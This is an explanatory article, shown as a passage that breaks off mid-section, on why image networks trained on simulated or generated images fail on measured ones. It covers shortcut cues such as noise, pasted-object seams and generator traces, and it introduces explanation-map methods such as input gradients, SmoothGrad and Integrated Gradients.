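# Using explanation maps to find out why image models trained on simulations fail on real images

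## Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

A program computes a simulated image from a model of a scene and a sensor, while a physical sensor, such as a camera or a radar, records a measured image. Engineers often train image-recognition networks on simulated images because they are cheap to produce. When the networks are then run on measured images, they frequently make far more mistakes than on new images from the same simulator. One possible cause is that the simulated images contain regularities that measured images lack, and the network comes to depend on them. Explanation maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output, are one way to check whether this has happened.

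### Why people train on simulated images

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and people have to label photographs. In a simulation, the label is available before the image is rendered, because the program placed the object in the scene. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving simulator that traces rays from the camera into the scene and returns the identity and position of whatever each ray hits. This labels every pixel with little computation. On a real road, measuring even the distance to an object usually requires adding a lidar (a laser range-finder).

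Simulated data has advantages besides its labels. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) lists acquisition cost, privacy and safety as further barriers to real data, and notes that a simulator can produce rare street objects, such as fire hydrants, on demand. Simulation can also model sensors that nobody has built. The driving simulator's developers compared two virtual cameras that differed only in pixel size, 3 microns against 6, to see how far away a network could recognise cars and pedestrians. The same reasons apply outside ordinary photography. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) includes radar and drone detection among the fields that now train on simulated data.

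### From object model to image

In the physical world, light leaves a source, interacts with the shapes and materials of a scene, passes through a lens and lands on a sensor, which records it imperfectly. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020) notes that computer graphics has a model for each of these steps. The driving simulator shows how they fit together:

1. A database holds object models, each a mesh of small triangles with materials assigned to its parts. At the time of publication it had more than 200 buildings, 100 vehicles and 80 pedestrians.
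2. A traffic simulator places the moving objects on a street, and a second program places the static ones.
3. A ray tracer follows rays from each point of the sensor surface, through a model of the lens, into the scene, and computes how much light of each wavelength arrives at that point.
4. A sensor model converts this light into pixel voltages and then into digital values, using the colour filter, the pixel size and several kinds of electronic noise.

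For a radar, the physics in the third step concerns echoes of radio waves, but the order of work is similar.

Each step of a simulation requires someone to choose settings, and those choices affect the resulting images. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) built *VisDA*, a public test of transfer from renderings to photographs, by rendering 1,907 object models from twenty camera angles under four light directions. The ratio of ambient light to sunlight was always 1 to 3, and the camera always framed the whole object with a margin around it. No collection of photographs has those properties. *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2017) suggests treating realism as a product of factors, one for each step, so that excellent lighting cannot make up for a poor scene layout. Noise is a common weak factor. Liu and David observe that simulated data tend to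 be clean, and that artificial noise added afterwards is rarely as complex as the noise in a working environment.

### Distribution shift and the size of the gap

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label. The simulator and its settings define a probability distribution $P_{\text{sim}}(x, y)$, which describes how often the simulator produces image $x$ with label $y$. The real sensor and the places where people use it define another distribution, $P_{\text{real}}(x, y)$. Distribution shift means that the two differ. Since $P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, they can differ in how common each class is, in how members of a class look, or in both.

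A network $f$ trained on draws from $P_{\text{sim}}$ has two accuracies:

$$A_{\text{sim}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{sim}}}[f(x)=y], \qquad A_{\text{real}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{real}}}[f(x)=y].$$

The synthetic-to-real gap is $A_{\text{sim}} - A_{\text{real}}$, the model's accuracy on simulated images minus its accuracy on measured ones. Developers estimate $A_{\text{sim}}$ on simulated images held out from training and $A_{\text{real}}$ on labelled measured images. Labelled measured images are often scarce, so the estimate of $A_{\text{real}}$ can be rough. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 80 percent, for example, its standard error is 4 percentage points.

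A simulator-only cue is a feature $c(x)$ that carries information about the label under $P_{\text{sim}}$, but under $P_{\text{real}}$ either never occurs or has no relation to the label.

VisDA gives an extreme example of the gap. Peng and colleagues took AlexNet, an early image network already trained on ordinary photographs, and trained it further on renderings of twelve kinds of object. It scored 99.92 percent on held-out renderings and 28.12 percent on photographs, a gap of almost 72 points. The simulator doesn't explain the whole gap, because photographs are harder than renderings for any model. The same network trained on photographs reached 87.26 percent on held-out photographs. About 59 of the 72 points can therefore be attributed to the choice of training images, and the other 13 or so to the difficulty of the photographs.

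Those figures are nine years old, and both networks and renderers have improved. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues trained detectors for 32 industrial parts on simulated images alone and tested them on 508 measured images. Their best version scored 95.1 out of 100 on a common detection measure, which accepts a predicted box if it overlaps the true one by about half. Adding ten real images to the training set raised the score to 98.8, so training on simulated images alone still left a small gap. *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (2022) cites earlier work in which networks trained on physically based simulations detected cars in real camera images almost as well as networks trained on real images. Networks trained on renderings without correct optics and sensor models did worse.

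How much performance drops on real images also depends on the score used. The detector in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) was also trained only on simulated images. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, fell only slightly, from 99.46 percent on simulated images to 97.38 percent on real ones. Its recall, the share of objects present that it finds, fell from 98.54 to 75.49 percent.

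### Wheat leaves

A case from agriculture shows the gap under conditions that look favourable to the simulator. In *Self-Supervised Plant Phenotyping by Combining Domain Adaptation with 3D Plant Model Simulations*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023) wanted to count the leaves of wheat seedlings in field photographs by detecting leaf tips. Labelling the tips by hand is slow because they are tiny and the leaves overlap.

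Their simulator starts from a botanical model that grows a three-dimensional wheat canopy. The team projected photographs of real soil and scans of real leaves onto the virtual surfaces. A ray tracer then renders the canopy through a virtual camera, and the program puts a 12-by-12-pixel box on every leaf tip. One local computer produced 15,000 images in 40 hours.

Li and colleagues report that detectors trained on these images did very well on other simulated images. However, the detectors failed on 400 field photographs from China. The table gives the root mean square error of the leaf-tip count for three detectors, each trained in three ways. CycleGAN, in the last column, is a pair of networks that learn to restyle images of one kind as images of another. Here it made the simulated images look like field photographs while leaving the leaf tips in place, so the automatic labels stayed valid.

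| Detector | Trained on simulated images | Trained on field photographs | Trained on simulated images restyled by CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34.8 | 19.0 | 8.7 |
| TasselNetV2+ | 43.8 | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| P2PNet | 59.8 | 23.5 | 9.8 |

For Faster R-CNN, the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, was −3.30 after training on simulated images, 0.61 after training on photographs and 0.94 after training on restyled images. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average count every time. The errors in the table are safer to rely on than the $R^2$ values. On a fixed set of test images, a larger error should always bring a lower $R^2$, yet P2PNet has a much larger error than Faster R-CNN and a higher $R^2$ (−1.10 against −3.30). The paper also gives two figures for the number of photographs used in the middle column,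 1,500 in one place and 400 in another. Either number is a small fraction of 15,000, and training on photographs still gave better results than training on simulated images.

Li and colleagues then built reduced versions of the simulator to find which part was responsible. Each version varied only one or two of leaf texture, soil background and lighting. For each, they restyled the output with CycleGAN and retrained Faster R-CNN. Varying leaf texture alone gave an error of 44.5, soil alone 31.2 and lighting alone 27.3, while varying all three gave the 8.7 in the table. Lighting was the most important single factor, which they connect with the shadows that leaves cast.

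That is useful to whoever maintains the simulator, but it does not show why the detector failed. The network may have been trained without hard shadows and so been unable to detect leaf tips in them. Or it may have learned to recognise tips by a feature that only the renderer produces, such as an unusually clean edge against the soil, which is absent from field images. Either problem would cause missed leaf tips, but the first calls for more varied training images and the second for removing the false cue. Telling them apart requires evidence about which features the network uses.

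### Shortcut learning

The clean edge in this imagined case would be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world ones. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

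They also built a toy version, in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or going by position. The network learned to go by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the layout changed.

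Those three rules all give the right answer on images from the training distribution, so no test on such images can tell them apart. Held-out simulated images come from the same $P_{\text{sim}}$ as the training images and contain the same simulator-only cues, so a network that relies on such a cue can still score well on them. A low score on measured images can reveal that something is wrong, but it does not identify the feature at fault.

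### What an explanation map is

An explanation map is an array with the same height and width as the input image. It is computed for one model, one image and one output, such as the score for "horse", and each entry estimates how much that pixel or region contributed to the output. Software usually displays it as a heatmap over the picture. Methods define contribution differently. Some measure how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, while others divide the output among the pixels so that the shares add up to it.

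An explanation map shows where the important pixels are, but not which feature there the network responded to. High scores along the border of a vehicle could reflect the vehicle's outline, the brightness of the ground beside it or a rendering flaw where the two meet. A map also doesn't trace how the network got from pixels to answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, write that no explanation of the whole causal chain is available so far, and that most methods give importance scores instead. Finally, a map of a simulated image contains no information about measured images, so somebody has to check separately whether the highlighted feature also occurs in those.

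### The horse and the source tag

The study by Lapuschkin and colleagues is the best-known early case in which explanation maps exposed a cue that nobody had intended the model to use. Its title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see them.

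Lapuschkin and colleagues used ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already used maps to look for flaws in this collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as "horse", but their maps for certain horse pictures looked entirely different. The network's highest scores lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's lay in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and the test pictures came from the same collection, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

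The maps suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, and tests with edited images confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures markedly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but hardly changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network also had a flaw, which was harder to find. It accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding came out as plain blue. The network used that blue as a sign of an aeroplane. People who inspected maps for all twenty classes by eye had missed this. The researchers discovered it only when they grouped the maps automatically by similarity, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis, and found that the aeroplane maps fell into sharply separate clusters. Changing the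 padding then strongly affected the network's output.

Researchers have since found such cues in many other fields. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes medical-imaging models that respond to properties of the scanner and networked-device models that exploit sensor-specific noise.

The source tag came from how people had collected the photographs. A simulator can add similar cues to every image it produces, such as a fixed ratio of lights, a noiseless background or an edge that is too clean. A network trained on these images may learn to use features that measured images lack. We then need to identify those features and find out whether relying on them explains the network's errors on measured images.

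## Why networks learn cues that exist only in the simulator

Training changes a network's weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training images. When all of those images come from a simulator, the loss is an average over the simulator's distribution:

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{sim}}}\big[\ell(f_w(x), y)\big].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. $P_{\text{real}}$ does not appear in the formula. Any feature that predicts the label under $P_{\text{sim}}$ can lower the loss, whether it comes from the object or from the renderer.

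A linear rule makes the process easy to follow. The rule multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the results into a score $s$, and answers $+1$ if $s$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. With the common logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1+e^{-ys})$, each training step changes $w_j$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_j\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{ys}}\right].$$

If all weights start at zero, the fraction is ½ for every image, and the first step is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,x_j]$. That average is largest for features that track the label most strongly. Later the fraction shrinks towards zero on images that the rule already gets right by a wide margin. Once a strong cue is enough to get most images right by a wide margin, little gradient remains to increase the other weights. This account leaves out the features that a deep network builds during training, but a deep network minimises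 the same kind of average.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two equally common kinds of vehicle, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It receives two numbers. The first, $x_1$, describes the vehicle itself, and the second, $x_2$, is the strength of some rendering artefact. In simulated images

$$x_1 \sim N(y, 1), \qquad x_2 \sim N(3y, 1),$$

where $N(m, 1)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1, and the two numbers vary independently within each class. The artefact separates the classes three times as widely as the vehicle does.

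The best possible rule compares how probable the two numbers are under each label. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is $2x_1 + 6x_2$, so the rule outputs $+1$ when $x_1 + 3x_2 > 0$. This score has mean $10y$ and variance $1 + 9 = 10$. The rule's accuracy is $\Phi(10/\sqrt{10}) = \Phi(3.16)$, or 99.9 percent, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A rule that uses only $x_1$ has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84 percent.

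On measured images, let $x_1$ behave exactly as before, so that only the artefact changes.

| Artefact $x_2$ on measured images | Accuracy of $x_1 + 3x_2$ | Accuracy of $x_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, $N(0, 1)$ | 62% | 84% |
| Always 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Always −3 | 50% | 84% |
| Weaker link to the label, $N(0.5y, 1)$ | 79% | 84% |
| Reversed link, $N(-3y, 1)$ | 0.6% | 84% |

When $x_2$ is pure noise, the score's standard deviation stays at $\sqrt{10}$ but its mean falls from $10y$ to $y$, so accuracy is $\Phi(0.32)$. When $x_2$ is always 0, the rule reduces to $x_1$. When $x_2$ is always −3, the score is $x_1 - 9$, which is negative for practically every vehicle, so the rule predicts $-1$ and is right half the time.

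The artefact is absent in both the "always 0" and "always −3" rows. With 0, the classifier does no worse than a rule that never used the artefact, but with −3 it is useless. The difference comes from the value that the network computes for the feature when the artefact is missing. In this simulator, −3 is typical of one class, whereas 0 lies halfway between the two. Finding that a cue is missing from measured images therefore does not establish that it causes the errors there.

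A developer who compares the two rules on held-out simulated images will keep the one that depends on the artefact, because it scores 99.9 percent against the other's 84. Testing on simulated images can thus favour the model that does worse on measured images. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) tabulates results from a 2019 contest to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation from pictures, which ranked entries on simulated images. The winner's error score rose from 0.0094 on those images to 0.3752 on photographs of a physical mock-up, a factor of 40. The runner-up's rose from 0.0215 to 0.1140, less than a third of the winner's error on the photographs.

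Training a generative classifier instead would make no difference in the two-feature example. Such a classifier learns what images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and then classifies with Bayes' rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes this method on the hypothesis that a model of the entire image will depend less on shortcuts. But a correct model of each class under $P_{\text{sim}}$ again gives $x_1 + 3x_2$, because the artefact is the better evidence in simulated images.

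### Three kinds of mismatch

The rows of the table, together with one case that they leave out, correspond to different faults in a simulator.

Some features occur only in simulated images, like the clean edge around the wheat leaf in the hypothetical example. As that example showed, the harm they do depends on how the network responds when they are missing.

Other features occur in both kinds of image, but their link to the label is weaker, reversed or gone in measured images. Even a feature that still carries true information can make predictions worse, because the network gives it the weight it learned from simulated images. If $x_2$ has mean $my$ on measured images, the combined rule beats using $x_1$ alone only when $(1+3m)/\sqrt{10} > 1$, that is, when $m$ exceeds 0.72.

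A possible example comes from electron microscopy. In *A deep learning approach to identify local structures*, Madsen, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network on simulated images to count the atoms stacked in each column of a gold nanoparticle. In one simulated image, the network counted four atoms in a column that held five. The researchers suspect that it had learned to expect fewer atoms in columns at edges and corners. In a real particle, the link between edges and column height depends on how the particle forms, whereas in the simulation it depends on the program that cuts the particles from a crystal and roughens their surfaces. Madsen and colleagues did not test the counting on measured images.

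Finally, measured images can contain features that the simulator never draws. Let $x_3$ be such a feature, equal to 0 in every training image. The product $y\,x_3$ in the training step is then always 0, so the weight $w_3$ keeps its random initial value. Suppose that value is 1 and $x_3$ has a standard deviation of 10 on measured images. The spread of the score rises from $\sqrt{10}$ to $\sqrt{110}$, and accuracy falls from 99.9 to 83 percent, even if $x_1$ and $x_2$ behave as they did in the simulator. This drop comes from a weight that training never changed, rather than from a false cue that the network learned.

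Madsen and colleagues used weight decay to guard against learning cues that exist only in the simulator. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need to fit the training images. They write that such weights are harmless in training but may hurt performance on experimental images. They report that a moderate penalty improved results on these images, but give no numbers.

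A network's response to unfamiliar content is hard to predict. When Madsen and colleagues applied a network trained on gold particles to gold resting on cerium oxide, it confidently marked the atoms in the gold but not those in the oxide. They attribute this partly to the training set and partly to the angle of the oxide crystal. By contrast, *Probing electron beam induced transformations on a single defect level* (Roccapriore, Boebinger and colleagues, 2022) lists disordered regions mistaken for atoms among the systematic errors of its simulation-trained networks. Explanation maps of simulated images cannot expose this kind of fault.

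### Missing or overly regular noise

Madsen and colleagues also trained a network to mark every atom in a sheet of graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick. Microscopists use as few electrons as they can, to avoid damaging the sample, so the images are noisy. The simplest way to imitate this is to draw a random electron count for each pixel independently. Such noise is white, which means that it is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, from broad patches down to single-pixel speckle. A real detector spreads each electron's signal over neighbouring pixels and so weakens the finest speckle. The team described the effect with a modulation transfer function, the share of contrast that survives at spatial frequency $q$:

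$$\text{MTF}(q) = \frac{1-c_1}{1+\left(\dfrac{q}{2c_2 q_N}\right)^{c_3}} + c_1 .$$

Here $q_N$ is the highest frequency that the pixels can represent. The team drew new values of $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for each training step. When these values are in the middle of their ranges, about half the contrast remains at $q_N$.

Madsen and colleagues considered it essential to include the detector's response in the simulation because otherwise the network might learn to detect atoms by "the absence of pure white noise". Each pixel in this task is labeled as atom or background, so noise can serve as a cue. If empty background contains only white noise, any departure from white noise indicates an atom. In a measured image the noise is not white anywhere, so a network that relied on this cue could detect atoms throughout. Including the detector's response was a precaution, and they report no network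 trained without it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Mergaert, Zou and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison for another sensor, a camera that counts single photons, in *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging*. The camera's images contain dark counts, which are detections without any light, and crosstalk, in which a detection at one pixel also registers at a neighbour. The team simulated the camera, trained the same classifier on rendered handwritten digits under several noise models, and tested each version on recordings of the same 64 printed digits. The table gives the results for the dimmest lighting, 0.15 lux.

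| Noise in the training images | Simulated digits correct (of 64) | Real digits correct (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Full noise model | 61 | 60 |
| No crosstalk | 61 | 56 |
| Dark counts at the same rate in every pixel | 61 | 47 |
| No dark counts | 61 | 21 |
| Neither dark counts nor crosstalk | 61 | 24 |

Each network's simulated test used its own noise model, and all five networks scored the same. Their scores on real recordings ranged from 21 to 60. The noise model with uniform dark counts had the right average amount of noise, about one false count per pixel in each frame, and lacked only the real chip's pattern of noisier and quieter pixels. Yet the network trained with it recognised 13 fewer digits than the one trained with the full model. In brighter light, at 1.85 lux, the same simplification lowered the score by only two digits, which could be chance in a sample of 64.

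Dark counts are no more frequent for a 3 than for an 8, so leaving them out of the simulator could not have helped the network tell digits apart. These losses probably come from unfamiliar content rather than a false cue. Overly clean noise becomes a cue when it differs between classes, or between the object and its surroundings.

Real sensors can also produce structure where a simulator has none. *Tactile MNIST* (2025), a test in which a robot identifies digits by touch, uses depth maps estimated from a tactile sensor's images. Maps estimated from real images contain small, structured bumps even when the sensor touches nothing. The developers had to add such empty-touch maps to the simulated training data before their models worked on real touches.

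### Borders around pasted objects

Cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another takes less work than rendering a whole scene. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, did this with household products such as cereal boxes and drink cans. A network outlined each product automatically, and a program pasted the cut-outs onto 1,548 photographs of indoor scenes. Each pixel came from a real photograph, but the cutting left a faint seam around every product, and the background had no such seams. A detector could therefore find products by detecting seams, without learning much about what the products look like.

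Dwibedi and colleagues tested this by varying how they blended the cut-outs into the scenes. They trained the same detector on each version and scored it on real kitchen photographs using mean average precision, a detection measure with a maximum of 100.

| Blending of the pasted objects | Score on real kitchens |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the border | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
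| A mixture of all three | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated under different blends | 73.7 |

In the last version, several training images show the same objects in the same places and differ only at the borders. The correct answer is the same for all of them, which discourages the detector from relying on any one kind of border. This version improved the scores for nine of the eleven products compared with no blending.

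Poisson blending alone was worse than no blending. One possible explanation is that it only replaces one consistent border with another. But *DeePaste* (2021), which presents a later method that uses an inpainting network to fill in the area around a pasted object, notes that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object. That alone might make detectors trained on such images do badly.

*A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) found the same general result, with plain pasting scoring worst and a mixture of four blending methods scoring best. However, both studies infer from the detector's scores that it depends on borders. More varied training images often help for other reasons, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the gain came from breaking the border cue.

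### Idealised objects and missing physics

The object models used in simulations are usually more regular than real objects. In a perfect sheet of graphene, the atoms form a honeycomb, so each atom's position can be predicted from its neighbours. A network trained only on perfect sheets could learn to complete this pattern, and might then report atoms where a damaged sheet has none. Madsen and colleagues wanted correct positions for displaced atoms as well, so they decided against training on either ideal sheets or ideal sheets with defects added.

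To generate training structures, one program scattered points at random with a minimum spacing and divided the plane into cells, one around each point. It placed carbon atoms at the corners of the cells, evened out the cells a little and cut up to four holes. The resulting structures were mostly hexagons, with many polygons of five, seven or eight sides. After training on 500 of them, the network found every atom in a measured image of an undamaged sheet, although the training set contained no regular honeycomb.

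Simulators can also model light or contact incompletely. The renderer for the dataset that followed the 2019 spacecraft contest shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula. Its images lack the mirror-like highlights, hard shadows and saturated pixels of real photographs. Dolgov trained a network on these images and tested it on photographs of the mock-up, some in diffuse light and some under a lamp that imitates direct sunlight. Random guessing gives a rotation error of about 2.21 radians.

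Dolgov first raised the number of training images from 4,000 to 28,000 and gave the network's final layers richer features. The error fell from 1.65 to 1.03 radians on simulated images but only from 2.04 to 1.99 under the lamp. Dolgov then also trained the last stage of the underlying image network, which lowered the error to 0.32 on simulated images and 1.53 under the lamp. Some of what the network learned from the simulator therefore carried over, but better scores on simulated images were a poor guide to how much. The network's uncertainty estimates also failed. Dolgov calibrated them to include the true rotation for 90 percent of simulated images, but under the lamp they included it for only 9 to 15 percent. These results do not identify the features responsible. The network may have relied on a false regularity in the shading, or its training images may not have included similar highlights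 and shadows.

The likely fault is clearer in *SimTac* (2025), a simulator for touch sensors in which a camera watches a soft membrane. A classifier trained on its output recognised the shape of the object pressing on the membrane in 100 percent of simulated images and 91.3 percent of real ones. It mostly confused similar shapes. On the real sensor, flat objects did not make full contact with the curved membrane, and the wide-angle lens distorted the imprint. The imprint appears in both kinds of image, but its outline matches the object's true shape less reliably in the real ones.

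### Repeated backgrounds

A simulator with few backgrounds can create a cue by pairing particular objects with particular backgrounds. Suppose it has twenty vehicle models, ten in each of two classes, and always places each model on its own patch of ground. The ground then identifies the vehicle and therefore its class. Rendering another million views does not weaken this cue, because the pairing stays the same. Choosing each image's background at random from a pool shared by all classes removes the link, apart from chance associations that fade as the number of images grows. Dwibedi and colleagues chose their kitchen and office scenes this way.

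If every simulated image has the same background, the background carries no information about the class, but it can still cause errors. The network never learns to ignore other backgrounds, so a new one can shift the score for every image, much as $x_2 = -3$ did. When the task is to find or outline an object, anything that differs from the fixed background must belong to the object, so the network can learn to rely on that difference. Some simulated radar images have this problem because their ground is uniformly dark.

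### Traces of the image generator

Some developers fill gaps in a training set with pictures from an image generator, a network trained on existing images to produce new ones. These pictures are generated rather than simulated, because the network has no explicit model of a scene or a sensor. But they provide the clearest evidence of what can happen when the images for different classes come from different sources.

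*The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, 2024) studies a classifier for holographic stickers that prove a product is authentic. Peeling a sticker off reveals a grid pattern, which the classifier has to recognise in smartphone scans. There were only about 20,000 real scans of peeled stickers, compared with 240,000 of intact ones. The team trained two kinds of image generator, a GAN and a diffusion model, separately for each class. They then trained the classifier on different mixtures of training data and tested it only on real scans, measuring balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

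| Intact stickers in training | Peeled stickers in training | Intact, correct | Peeled, correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| GAN | GAN | 99% | 69% | 83% |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | 88% | 73% | 81% |
| GAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Diffusion | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |

Replacing both classes with generated images cost 8 to 10 points. Replacing only one of them did far more damage, even though this left more real images in the training set. In the mixed sets, any trace of the generator meant "intact" and its absence meant "peeled". All the test scans were real, so most looked peeled to the classifier. With larger images from the GAN it called every scan peeled and scored exactly 50 percent, which is the "always −3" row of the worked example. (The 76 percent in the last row does not fit its own class figures, which average 69.)

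To find the trace, Wimmer and colleagues compared the spatial frequencies in 5,000 generated images $S_i$ and 5,000 real ones $R_i$:

$$FP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(S_i)| - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(R_i)|,$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into its frequencies. A perfect generator would give values near zero everywhere. The GAN instead produced a distinct grid, probably from the operation that enlarges its images, and each combination of generator and class had its own pattern. Two published methods for removing such fingerprints hardly changed them and mostly lowered accuracy further. The study therefore shows that the classifier separated real images from generated ones, but not that it used these particular frequencies to do so. The GAN's images were also visibly blurrier than real scans.

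*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its networks learn new classes in stages and no longer have the old photographs, so a generator supplies substitutes. At each stage, only the new classes have real photographs, and the networks misclassified real photographs of old classes as belonging to the newest ones. The paper treats a network's internal features as a sum of a class part, a source part and noise, and estimates the source part by comparing real and generated images of the same new classes. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, average accuracy was 33.27 percent without correction, 58.46 percent with the estimated source part suppressed, and 69.73 percent with the full method. Weakening the source part worked better than removing it completely,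 which suggests that this part also contained some information about the classes.

The trace can come from something other than the generator. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) cites work by Grommelt and colleagues on collections in which real and generated pictures differed in JPEG compression and resolution. By the same logic, if a developer fills one rare class with simulated images and uses real images for the others, every difference between the renderer and the camera becomes a cue for that class.

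If images of all classes come from one source, a network cannot use a shared trace to tell the classes apart, but the trace can still reduce its accuracy on real images. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, added noise to real training photographs and then removed it with the generator Stable Diffusion, which left its artefacts in otherwise accurate pictures. Any amount of this treatment made networks less accurate at distinguishing aircraft models. On ImageNet, whose categories are mostly broader, accuracy fell noticeably only when the treatment was fairly strong. Even then, training on the treated photographs worked better than training on pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from scratch. Those pictures often showed aircraft with the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, so a network trained on them could learn a false link between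 an aircraft's parts and its name.

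## How explanation maps and surrogate explanations are computed

There are two main ways to compute an explanation map. Some methods differentiate the network's output with respect to the pixels. Others alter the image, run the network again and compare the outputs. Both use a frozen model, meaning its weights stay fixed.

Here $x$ is an image with pixels $x_1, \dots, x_D$, and $f(x)$ is the network's output for one class, either a raw score or a probability. The running example is a radar image of a vehicle, divided into three regions. The target is the vehicle itself, which returns strong echoes and looks bright. The shadow is the dark area next to it, where the vehicle blocks the radar beam. The background is everything else, and in measured images it contains clutter, the echoes from ground and vegetation.

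### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest map is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

A large value means that a tiny change in pixel $i$ would change the output a lot. A positive value means that brightening the pixel raises the output. One backward pass through the network, as in training, computes the whole map.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature, not how much each feature contributes to it. In the earlier two-feature vehicle classifier, with score $x_1 + 3x_2$, the gradient is $(1, 3)$ for every image, even a measured one where the artefact $x_2$ is 0 and adds nothing to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives $x_1$ and $3x_2$, which add up to the score. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that pixels with value 0 then never show up,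 so the map for a black ball on a white background cannot highlight the ball. For a radar image, the same multiplication would erase a fully black shadow or background from the map.

Gradients also fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. Similarly, when a two-class network assigns a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the probability is about a thousandth of the gradient of the underlying score, which is a reason to explain scores rather than probabilities.

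Raw gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed a single pixel's derivatives while changing an image so slightly that a person could not tell the difference, and the derivatives swung strongly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

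In the researchers' tests, a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range worked well, and using more than 50 copies changed the maps little. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with.

The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies this as a source of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps. The problem should be worst for dark images, because a pixel at exactly 0 turns negative in half of the noisy copies.

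Displaying a gradient map also requires deciding whether to keep the signs of the gradients or take their absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for images of everyday objects, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Simulated radar images may be more like the digits in this respect.

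### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. The method compares the image with a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of any content. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

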